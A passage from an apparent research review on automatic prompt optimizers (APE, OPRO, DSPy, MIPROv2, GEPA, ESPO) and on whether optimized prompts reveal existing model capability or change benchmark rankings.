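*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) provides the best support. It tested three generations of models on the same kind of true-or-false logic problems, which used statements that contradict reality and included irrelevant facts so that a model could not rely on what it knew about the world. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 usually answered only "True" or "False" and scored 83%. With one worked example in the prompt, it wrote out its reasoning and scored 94%. GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning without being asked and scored 93.3% with the plain prompt.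 McGinness and Baumgartner found that the 2024 models did significantly better than GPT-4 only when the prompt contained no example. They attribute this to chain of thought that the developers had built in through training or hidden prompts.

GPT-4's own results make this persuasive. Its weights were frozen, and a prompt was enough to bring it level with its successor. A prompt that taught it to work backwards from the question raised its score to 98.7%, above the 96.7% that OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 achieved with a plain prompt. But these prompts also demonstrated a method, and simply telling GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its score to 75%. A defender of the task-engineering reading can therefore argue that the worked example supplied something GPT-4 lacked.

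Without such results from the older model, the inference is weak. o1-preview had further training and different weights, so its 96.0% on MedQA would be unsurprising whether or not GPT-4 had unused medical ability, and the score doesn't show which is true. Medprompt also left GPT-4 Turbo 5.8 points below that score, and the gap may reflect abilities that only the newer model had. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) similarly credits the newer model, in its title, with improvements in reading charts.

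Harding and Sharadin suggest that a skill which appears after very little fine-tuning was probably present beforehand. If a little training on how to lay out an answer had turned GPT-4 into o1-preview, that would suggest GPT-4 already had much of the newer model's capability. OpenAI has not published enough about o1-preview's training to apply this test.

The newer model, o1-preview, achieved a very high MedQA score without solved exam questions in the prompt. This slightly weakens the argument that Medprompt's examples supplied essential medical knowledge, though o1-preview may have learned more medicine in training and so needed the examples less.

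## How automatic prompt optimizers work and what they gained

People designed the prompts in most of the experiments so far. Since 2022, researchers have also built optimizers that design prompts automatically. An optimizer can try far more wordings than a person would, so it gives a better idea of how much a frozen model can do with the right prompt. But it relies on known answers, and often on a meta-model, and both can give the frozen model outside help.

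### The objective, and one round by hand

The main optimizers all work on versions of the same problem. Given n example questions, x₁ to xₙ, with known answers y₁ to yₙ, find the prompt p with the highest average score:

p* = argmax over p of (1/n) × Σ score(M(p, xᵢ), yᵢ)

M(p, xᵢ) is the frozen model's answer to question i with prompt p, and the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Argmax" means the prompt with the highest average score, and only the prompt changes during the search. Researchers then check the winning prompt on held-out questions. Nobody can score every possible text, so each method tries a limited set of candidates, and the methods differ mainly in how they produce them.

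In an invented example, an optimizer tries three prompts on ten word problems.

| Prompt | Questions solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Solve the problem." | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 5 of 10 |
| B: "Work through the problem one step at a time." | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 7 of 10 |
| C: "Convert everything to the same unit first." | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 6 of 10 |

A program that stops here returns B. To improve on B, APE could have a model reword it. OPRO would show a model all three prompts with their scores and ask for a better one. DSPy would take the seven correct solutions produced with B and put some of them into the prompt as worked examples. GEPA would drop A, because B solves everything that A does, but keep C, the only prompt that solves questions 6, 9 and 10. It would then have a model read some of a prompt's failed solutions and rewrite that prompt. If questions 6, 9 and 10 mix hours with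 minutes, a prompt that combines B and C might solve all ten. With so few questions, though, B's lead over C could easily be luck.

### APE: inferring the instruction from examples

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). It starts by giving a language model a few input-output pairs, such as singular nouns and their plurals, and having it infer the instruction that produced the outputs. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GFLOWPO*, print a template similar to APE's. The user tells the model that a friend read an instruction and wrote an output for each of five inputs, lists the pairs, and ends with "The instruction is" for the model to complete.

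APE samples the model repeatedly to get candidate instructions, 50 by default. It scores them on a small batch of training examples, discards the weak ones and tests the rest on more examples. It can also resample by having the model write variants of the best instructions. Resampling raised the average quality of the candidates but rarely produced a better top instruction, so Zhou and colleagues left it off by default.

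The tests of APE used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks. Averaged over the middle half of the results, they scored 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. On 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, APE matched or beat the default human prompt on 17. Scoring many candidates was important, because an earlier method that generated an instruction without searching did worse on all 24 short tasks.

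Zhou and colleagues also searched for a better version of "Let's think step by step". They collected correct solutions that InstructGPT had written with that phrase, then looked for the opening that made those solutions most probable. The best one began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". It raised the MultiArith score from 78.7% to 82.0% and the GSM8K score from 40.7% to 43.0%. These gains are small compared with the 61 points that the original phrase had added on MultiArith.

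InstructGPT could write the candidate instructions itself, so only the labelled pairs have to come from outside the model. For a task such as forming plurals, the instruction mainly identifies the task. The results therefore favour the view that better prompts reveal capabilities the model already had, though the capabilities were modest for the short tasks.

An optimizer can also raise a score without making the answers more useful. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, some of APE's instructions scored very high on truthfulness because the model replied "No comment". When Zhou and colleagues instead rewarded answers that were both true and informative, APE scored over 40%, compared with about 30% for a human prompt.

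### OPRO: learning from earlier scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the meta-model a record of earlier attempts. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), builds a meta-prompt from three solved training questions and the 20 best prompts so far, listed with their scores from lowest to highest. The meta-prompt ends with a request for a new prompt that scores as high as possible. The meta-model writes eight new prompts, and the program scores them on the tested model. This cycle repeats for 200 steps by default. On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues scored each prompt on about 260 training problems, so a full run could require over 400,000 answers.

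Their best-known results come from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model without instruction training. The phrase went at the start of the model's answer.

| Phrase | Who or what wrote it | GSM8K test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | People, as a starting point | 60.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | People | 71.8% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | APE | 58.8% |
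| "Break this down." | OPRO with PaLM 2-L as meta-model | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | OPRO with instruction-trained PaLM 2-L | 80.2% |

The last phrase scored 46.2 points higher than no instruction and 8.4 points higher than the human-written phrase. For each meta-model, Yang and colleagues list the phrase with the highest test score. Reporting the best of many prompts somewhat inflates the gain.

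"Break this down" is better evidence of existing capability than the more famous phrase. PaLM 2-L wrote it for itself, so no stronger model contributed, and the three words contain no arithmetic. When GPT-4 wrote the phrases, the best one scored only 74.5%, so using a more capable model to write prompts did not produce a better one here.

The gains were much smaller on text-bison, a related model that Google had trained to follow instructions. It scored 56.8% with no instruction, 64.4% with the human phrase and 65.6% with APE's. OPRO's best phrase scored 68.5%, but Yang and colleagues placed that phrase after the question, whereas they placed the human phrase before the question. The two OPRO phrases placed before the question scored 64.4% and 62.7%, no better than the human one. Some of OPRO's advantage on this model may therefore come from where the phrase was placed.

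Small changes in wording affected scores in ways that would be hard to predict. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which combines the two, scored only 49.4%. APE's phrase beat "Let's think step by step" on InstructGPT but trailed it by 13 points on PaLM 2-L. If scores depended only on a model's arithmetic ability, such paraphrases should score about the same.

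The record of scores evidently helped the meta-model. One run started with "Let's solve the problem", which scored about 60% on the training problems. At step 6 the meta-model wrote "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%, and at step 107 it wrote the deep-breath phrase. When it instead wrote 50 phrases at once, none beat the starting phrase.

OPRO's prompts also beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks with PaLM 2-L, and on 15 of 23 with text-bison. Each search used at most 50 labelled examples, and training scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores, so some prompts overfitted. The arithmetic phrase generalized better to new problems, scoring 95.3% on MultiArith, compared with 85.7% for "Let's think step by step".

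OPRO relies on several inputs from outside the tested model, namely labelled questions, solved examples for the meta-prompt and usually a different model as the meta-model. It uses no written feedback. Yang and colleagues tried giving the meta-model examples of questions that earlier prompts had got wrong, but this did not help, apparently because the meta-model could not identify the cause of the errors.

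### Small models as their own optimizers

OPRO can fail when a weaker model has to write its own prompts. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) ran it on GSM8K, using each model both to write the prompts and to answer the questions.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same phrase with two solved examples | OPRO's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
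| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

Three of the four smaller models scored lower with OPRO's prompt than with the human phrase. Llama 2 70B lost 11.4 points with "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with word problems. OPRO found the same phrase for Llama 2 7B, but there it was the best of the three prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models cannot optimize their own prompts, which fits most of the table but not the Llama 2 7B result.

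The results also depended heavily on human wording. In OPRO, a person writes the request in the meta-prompt, and four versions of that request led Llama 2 13B to phrases that scored between 10.4% and 31.2%.

These failures are weak evidence of how well the models do arithmetic. Llama 2 70B solved 48.7% of the problems when the prompt included two examples, so its 28.0% with OPRO reflects a poor search. A tester who relied on OPRO alone would have underestimated the model by more than 20 percentage points.

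Training the prompt writer can overcome the problem. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned small models to write prompts, rewarding them according to how many labelled questions the tested model answered correctly. On six text-classification tasks, a Llama model averaged 55.4% with hand-written prompts and 78.1% with prompts from a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter Gemma model. This training used the labels to change the prompt writer's weights, but left the Llama model's weights fixed.

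### DSPy: compiling a program of prompts

Many applications call a language model several times. To answer a question about the birthplace of a film's director, a program might have the model write a search query, read the result, write a second query and then answer. A labelled dataset usually contains only the final answer, so nobody can directly score the queries.

DSPy, a programming framework that Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) describe in the paper of that name, treats such a program as something to compile. The programmer declares what each step takes in and produces, for example "question -> answer", without writing the full prompt. An optimizer then fills in the rest in three steps:

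1. It runs the program on training questions and records the input and output of every step.
2. It keeps the runs whose final answer passes the scoring rule.
3. It tries different sets of these successful runs as few-shot examples and keeps the set with the best score.

Khattab and colleagues call collecting successful runs "bootstrapping." It yields examples of good search queries without anyone having to write them. By default, the model being tested produces the runs, but a programmer can use a stronger program as a teacher to produce them.

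For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the paper's introduction reports an increase from 33% to 82%. That increase combines several changes and compares a score on development questions with one on test questions. The scores on the 300 development questions separate the changes better, though the search also used those questions to choose examples. GPT-3.5 scored 33.1% with eight random examples that contained answers but no reasoning. Having it write out its reasoning raised the score to 63.0%, replacing the examples with its own successful solutions raised it to 80.3%, and voting among several compiled programs raised it to 88.3%. More than half of the gain therefore came from having the model write out its reasoning, a step that a person had put into the program before any optimization.

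On the test questions, GPT-3.5 scored 72.9% with its own solutions as examples and 72.4% with human-written ones. As with Medprompt, human expertise in the examples added nothing measurable. This suggests the examples mainly helped the model use arithmetic it already knew.

Another result supports the same interpretation. A program that prompted GPT-3.5 for a direct answer scored 25.2%, and two rounds of bootstrapping raised this to 61.7%. When Khattab and colleagues inspected the compiled prompts, they found examples in which the model reasoned inside the space meant for the answer, so the search had found a way to give the model more computation.

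The programmer contributes more on HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that each require two Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 answered 31.5% correctly from memory with a few examples. A program with two searches scored 31.2% with ordinary examples and 39.6% with bootstrapped ones, a gain of 8.4 points. Several compiled programs combined scored 45.6% on half of the test set. This final system also depends on a search engine and on a person's decision to search twice, so its score is a result for the whole system.

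Both experiments used 200 labelled training questions and no written feedback. Khattab and colleagues argue that researchers should specify the program and compiling strategy when they compare models on GSM8K. That proposal is close to the task-engineering reading, although their own evidence often favours the view that the model already had the skill.

### MIPROv2: searching over instructions and examples together

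The first version of DSPy improved examples but did not rewrite instructions. In *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) added MIPRO, which does both. Later studies use an updated version, MIPROv2, and cite the same paper.

MIPRO first bootstraps several sets of examples for each step of the program. A meta-model then writes candidate instructions from a summary of the dataset, a summary of the program and some successful runs. Finally, the optimizer searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. With ten instructions and ten example sets for each of two steps, there would be 10,000 combinations, too many to test in full. MIPRO scores some of them on small batches and fits a statistical model that predicts which choices work well together. It tries the most promising combinations next and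 periodically scores the best so far on the whole training set.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on seven tasks, with up to 500 training examples for each. The table gives average test scores over five runs. "Instructions only" is MIPRO without examples, and "examples only" is DSPy's bootstrapping with random search.

| Task | No optimization | Instructions only | Examples only | MIPRO |
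|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic with nested negation (ScoNe) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with special answer formats | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Finding evidence for claims (HoVer) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Iris flower species | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, with a misspelling in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

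Examples were more useful than instructions on six of the seven tasks. The exception was the version of HotPotQA in which the required format depends on whether the answer is a person, a date or a place. A few examples cannot cover all the formatting rules, so an instruction helps more. But a person had written the rules into the starting prompt, and Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that their optimizers could not infer all of them otherwise.

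Different sets of successful examples led to very different scores. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues take this as a sign that good examples convey successful reasoning, not just the task's format. That is reasonable, since sets that all show the same format should otherwise work about equally well. The result somewhat supports the task-engineering reading, but the model usually wrote the reasoning in those examples itself.

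The largest gains should be interpreted with the most caution. The heart-disease task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, yet the unoptimized program scored 26.8%. A score this far below chance suggests that the program gave answers in the wrong form or consistently mixed up the labels. Fixing this could account for a large part of the 52-point gain from examples. The Iris examples, by contrast, pair flower measurements with species names, so they may have taught the model how to tell the species apart.

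MIPRO uses more material from outside the model being prompted than DSPy's basic method does. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the instructions for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the example solutions for ScoNe and HoVer, the two hardest tasks. The gains on those two tasks therefore cannot show what Llama could have done with prompts it wrote itself.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts after reading the errors

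The optimizers described so far learn from scores. A score of 0 does not show whether the model searched for the wrong article, misread it or answered in the wrong format. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, introduces an optimizer that also uses written information about what went wrong.

In each round, GEPA takes a prompt from its pool and tries it on a small batch of training questions. A feedback function returns a score and written feedback for each answer, such as a compiler error message or a list of the requirements the answer failed to meet. A language model reads the prompt, the full record of the run and this feedback, then writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation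 score.

In each round, GEPA revises a prompt chosen from those that do best on at least one validation question. It first removes any prompt that another matches or beats on every question. In the invented round above, only B and C would remain. B does best or ties for best on seven questions and C on six, so GEPA would choose B with probability 7/13 and C with probability 6/13. Always revising the prompt with the best overall score can leave the search stuck. On four tasks, that simpler rule gained 6.1 points on average, while GEPA's rule gained 12.4.

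Agrawal and colleagues used the same model to answer questions and to reflect on its errors, so the gains did not depend on a stronger meta-model. On six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 53.0% to 65.2%, whereas MIPROv2 reached 58.7%. GEPA also raised the score of Qwen3 8B more than MIPROv2 did, and that open model is not much larger than the smallest ones that failed with OPRO. Newer small models may be better at diagnosing their own mistakes, but written feedback also makes diagnosis easier, and no experiment here separates the two effects.

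The feedback itself can contribute a lot to the gain. In another test, GPT-4o wrote code for a new AMD chip, with up to ten attempts at each program. Its code used 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. GEPA raised this to 30.5%, and a single GEPA prompt for all the programs reached 26.9%. But the feedback function could look up sections of the chip's technical manual that matched the model's errors, and the optimizer could then write this knowledge into the prompt. This is clear evidence for the task-engineering reading.

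Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, to find a prompt that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The prompt had to keep the task description and the required answer format intact. Adding trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, reduced the score from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. GPT-5 Mini could still do the mathematics, so a very low score can be almost useless as a measure of ability even when the prompt describes the task correctly.

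### GEPA against reinforcement learning

GEPA is best known for the claim that it can outperform reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the program) per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The table gives Qwen3 8B's test scores.

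| Task | Baseline | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

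GEPA won on five of the six tasks and gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that language is often a richer medium for learning than a single number per answer, and that prompt optimization can therefore achieve more with fewer runs. The result is relevant to what the frozen model could already do, because changing the prompt raised the average score more than changing the weights did.

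The comparison between GEPA and GRPO suggests that a few thousand rollouts with written explanations were more useful than 24,000 without them, but it does not show that prompts are better than training in general. After 24,000 rollouts, GRPO had raised the HotPotQA score by only one point and slightly lowered the IFBench score, so the training had probably barely begun to work. Agrawal and colleagues note that other studies use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GEPA also received written explanations of why answers were wrong, while GRPO received only scores.

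GRPO did better by 6.0 points on AIME, where MIPROv2 fell below the baseline. Advice in a prompt, such as which article to look for next, may help more with search tasks than with difficult mathematics. But 6.0 points is only about two of the 30 AIME problems, so this is weak evidence for a difference between the tasks.

Part of the gain also transferred between models. When GPT-4.1 Mini used prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose 9.0 points, more than with MIPROv2 prompts made for it.

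### Why a search can find nothing

In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why prompt optimizers work on some tasks and fail on others. They ran GEPA on Qwen3-4B-Instruct using the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and the model's score on AIME 2025 went from 47.0% to 46.9%. On IFBench, GEPA raised the same model's score from 35.0% to 39.1%.

Their explanation is that the optimizer often cannot tell which prompt is better. If it tests several prompts, the scores will differ for two reasons:

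expected variance of scores = noise from random answers + real differences between prompts

If a model solves a question with probability q, the variance of its average score over m answers is q(1 − q)/m. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems and answers each one once. The standard error of its score is then about 9 percentage points, so the optimizer is unlikely to detect a prompt that is really 2 points better. Sampling more answers per problem reduces the noise but takes more compute.

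Adding more questions can make it harder to tell which prompts are better. On AIME, a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another, so the real differences between prompts tend to cancel out over a larger set. A larger set remains useful on IFBench, where a prompt that helps with one question usually helps with others too.

Gao and colleagues chose the two AIME 2024 problems on which candidate prompts differed most, and trained a prompt-writing model on only those two. The winning prompt raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 47.0% to 54.0% on AIME 2025 and from 54.4% to 62.2% on AIME 2026. It instructed the model to write down all its thinking, including doubts and dead ends, so it probably worked by making the model do more computation. The gain is good evidence that the prompt revealed existing capability, because two problems can hardly teach a model competition mathematics and the gain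 appeared on exams from later years.

The method is unreliable. Using another pair of problems raised the score by only 3.1 points, one run with a single problem lowered it, and on a smaller Qwen model the best gain on AIME 2025 was just over one point. But the successful run shows that a better prompt existed, even though GEPA failed on the same 30 problems.

### Starting from a deliberately bad prompt

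An optimizer's gain also depends on the prompt it starts with. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) observed in *ESPO* that optimizers finish within a point or two of each other when they start from a good prompt, so the researchers gave every method an intentionally weak one. For PUPA, the starting prompt was "Refuse to answer".

Liu and colleagues' own optimizer, ESPO, has a model sort all the training errors into a few patterns before it writes new prompts. They designed it partly to prevent what they call prompt bloat, in which GEPA keeps adding rules without improving accuracy. On seven tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 31.1% with the weak prompts, 44.0% after MIPROv2, 70.9% after GEPA and 74.7% after ESPO. ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter than GEPA's.

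On MMLU, Claude's score rose from 23.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, to 94.5%. ESPO had 70 training questions for this task, far too few to teach a model the subjects MMLU covers. Nearly all of the 71-point gain must therefore reflect knowledge Claude already had. The optimized prompt revealed this knowledge mainly because the experimenters' own bad prompt had kept it out of Claude's answers.

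Under the same procedure, weaker models get help from a stronger one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote the revised prompts. With ESPO, Qwen3 32B went from 15.0% to 91.4% on GSM8K. With GEPA, it reached only 35.4% from the same starting prompt, with the same model writing the revisions. So even with a strong model writing the revisions, a widely used optimizer failed to find a prompt that scored 56 points higher.

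## Which score should count: fixed prompts, optimized prompts and adapted test setups

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on the same questions, usually with the same prompt for every model. A better prompt raises some models' scores much more than others', so the choice of prompt can change the ranking. Whoever runs a leaderboard therefore has to choose between one prompt for all models, a tuned prompt for each, and a test setup adapted to each model's features.

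### Six models, five prompts

Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) runs many models on many benchmarks under uniform conditions. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, used it to test six models on seven benchmarks of reasoning, science, arithmetic and medicine. They compared five prompts:

1. HELM's usual prompt, with no examples and no request for reasoning.
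2. The same instruction in DSPy's standard template.
3. That template with a request to reason step by step.
4. The reasoning prompt with up to three solved examples, which a random search chose from the model's own successful answers.
5. A reasoning prompt from MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and examples together.

The table gives each model's average percentage over the seven benchmarks.

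| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy template | With reasoning | Searched examples | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |

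Across all six models, the template raised the average score from 60.5% to 61.4%, and the request for reasoning raised it to 66.2%. The two optimizers averaged 66.3%, so 4.8 of the 5.8 points gained came from having the models reason before they answered. Five of the models gained an average of 5.9 points from the request, but o3 Mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before every answer, lost half a point.

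To isolate the effect of reasoning, Aali and colleagues ran the optimized prompts on MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark of clinical calculations, with and without reasoning, keeping the instructions and examples the same. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without reasoning and 26.8% with it, while Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% and 21.7%. The averages without reasoning include the plain HELM prompt, on which GPT-4o scored 18.8%, so GPT-4o must have scored only about 20% on the optimized prompts without reasoning. The optimizers' examples and instructions therefore added about two points to GPT-4o's score without reasoning, and reasoning added several times as much.

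Two members of the team, Arnav Singhvi and Christopher Potts, had helped develop the optimizers, so they had no obvious motive to make them look weak. But the experiment was a limited test of what optimizers can do. Each search tried only 13 or 16 candidates and cost less than $10, and the searches for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had only 70 labelled questions. On that benchmark, MIPROv2's prompt lowered Llama's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. GEPA, which the team also tried on MMLU-Pro, averaged about 70% over the six models, compared with about 72% for simply asking the models to reason.

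Optimizers did better on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the template, 75.3% with reasoning and 78.8% with MIPROv2. Most of the other benchmarks consist of self-contained questions with short answers, which may leave an optimizer little to improve once the model is reasoning. GEPA's developers reported larger gains in their tests, some of them on programs that search for documents over several steps. Aali and colleagues did not test any programs of that kind.

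### Changes in the ranking

On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini scored 34.0% with the HELM prompt and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0%. When asked to reason, Claude scored 35.3%, while o3 Mini scored between 33.4% and 34.7% whatever the prompt. Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is well within the margin of error, which is about 3 points for each score. The two models are therefore better described as about equally good at this task than as having switched places, which is how Aali and colleagues count the result. The HELM prompt hid this similarity because only o3 Mini reasoned without being asked.

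When Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Some of these changes are convincing, such as the one on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, where GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 2.9 points with the HELM prompt but led it by 6.5 with the best prompts. Others are very small. Qwen3 4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size, on three benchmarks, but by only 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1 points. Taking each model's highest score on the test questions also slightly favours prompts that did well by chance. o3 Mini still ranked first overall, although its average lead over Claude shrank from about six points to about three.

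Rankings moved much more in *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software company SAP and Stanford. The researchers optimized the prompt separately for each of five models from 2024, which they anonymized for confidentiality. They tested the models on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own tasks, such as turning requests into database queries and extracting data from delivery notes. One optimizer, TextGrad, rewrote only the instructions, with GPT-4o criticizing each version. For the public benchmarks, the researchers also used a light version of MIPRO, which adds examples to the prompt.

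They measured how well the old and new rankings agreed with Kendall's tau. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Five models make ten pairs. If seven pairs are in the same order in both rankings and three are reversed, τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A small correction applies when two models tie.

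| Task | τ after optimizing instructions |
|---|---|
| Routing requests to a digital assistant | 0.95 |
| Answering from product documentation | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 0.11 |
| Writing database queries | 0.00 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | −0.11 |
| Advising on company products | −0.40 |

The mean is 0.23, so about 62% of pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Optimizing examples as well gave a mean of 0.36 on the three public benchmarks. After optimization, the best model on GSM8K also changed, from a closed commercial model to the smallest of the five, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

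These correlations probably overstate how much prompts matter. With only five models, a single swap between neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.8, and models with nearly equal scores can swap places by luck. This likely happened on OpenbookQA, which Sadjoli and colleagues list among the tasks the models were already very good at. They also ran each optimization only once. A second run might have produced a third ranking, so we can't tell how much of the change in ranking came from the search and how much from lasting differences between the models. The study is also not fully independent of Aali and colleagues' work, because Yifan Mai of Stanford is an author of both.

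For someone choosing a model, the more useful finding is that the top score rose on every task, including a 6.9% rise on the documentation task. However, some models scored lower, and the example search found no new prompt for one model on MMLU.

### Retrieved examples against an optimizer

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, compared techniques on a single model, GPT-4o-mini, with 200 test questions from each of six datasets. A plain prompt averaged 74.5%. They then gave each technique 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples to use:

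| Technique | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the examples in every prompt | 76.9 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| The five examples most similar to the question | 75.8 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| An optimizer that rewrites the instructions | 74.1 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

Retrieving similar examples from the largest pool raised the score by 3.8 points, or 46 of the 1,200 questions. The optimizer, modelled on a published method called PE2, scored slightly below the plain prompt.

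Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the top configurations, but their tests compared only the best and second-best scores on each dataset. On elementary mathematics, both of these scores came from retrieval, 66.0% with a pool of 300 examples and 65.5% with a pool of 200. The plain prompt scored 54.5%, which is 11.5 points below the best score. That gap is more than twice its standard error if we treat the scores as independent, but it is also the largest gain from retrieval on any dataset. The tests therefore don't show whether retrieval helps. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it did not, as the plain prompt scored 90.0% and retrieval scored between 87.5% and 89.5%.

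The design may also explain the optimizer's failure. The starting prompts required an answer without any explanation, and the optimizer had instructions to preserve the output format. It therefore probably could not find the change that helped most in the HELM experiment, letting the model reason before answering.

### What the reasoning gain means for the two readings

In the HELM experiment, the request for reasoning added only 26 tokens to the template and contained no facts, examples or methods for any of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, for example, a model given this prompt still had to supply the clinical formula itself. The optimizers could have supplied task knowledge through their examples and instructions, but on average they added almost nothing to the gain. This is good evidence that the models already had the capability to answer questions of this kind when allowed the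 extra computation that reasoning uses.

A defender of the task-engineering reading can reject that condition and say that Claude's ability at clinical calculation is the 21.0% it scored without reasoning. It is then hard to justify counting o3 Mini's 34.0%, which also depended on reasoning before the answer. The defender could reply that o3 Mini's tendency to reason is in its weights, whereas Claude needed an instruction. That difference matters to someone who will never give the instruction, but it concerns when the two models reason and tells us little about how well either can do clinical calculations.

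The case is different when the prompt contains information about the task. In Krazius and colleagues' experiment, retrieval improved steadily as the pool of labelled examples grew, as the task-engineering reading predicts, although increasing the pool from 100 to 300 examples improved the result by only 31 questions. SAP's tasks also depend on rules that a general model cannot know, such as how to assign requests to three company categories, and an optimized prompt could supply them.

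Even so, some of the gains there came only from better instruction following. On one delivery note, a commercial model had filled fields with "null" against the instructions. The optimized prompt corrected this, but the model could presumably read the note already.

### One shared prompt, or the best prompt for each model

The usual argument for giving every model the same prompt is comparability, since nobody can gain an advantage by spending more effort on the prompt. HELM's developers, as quoted by Aali and colleagues, also wanted to encourage models that work through ordinary language and do not need "model-specific incantations". This is a sensible goal for a general assistant, since most of its users will not tune their prompts.

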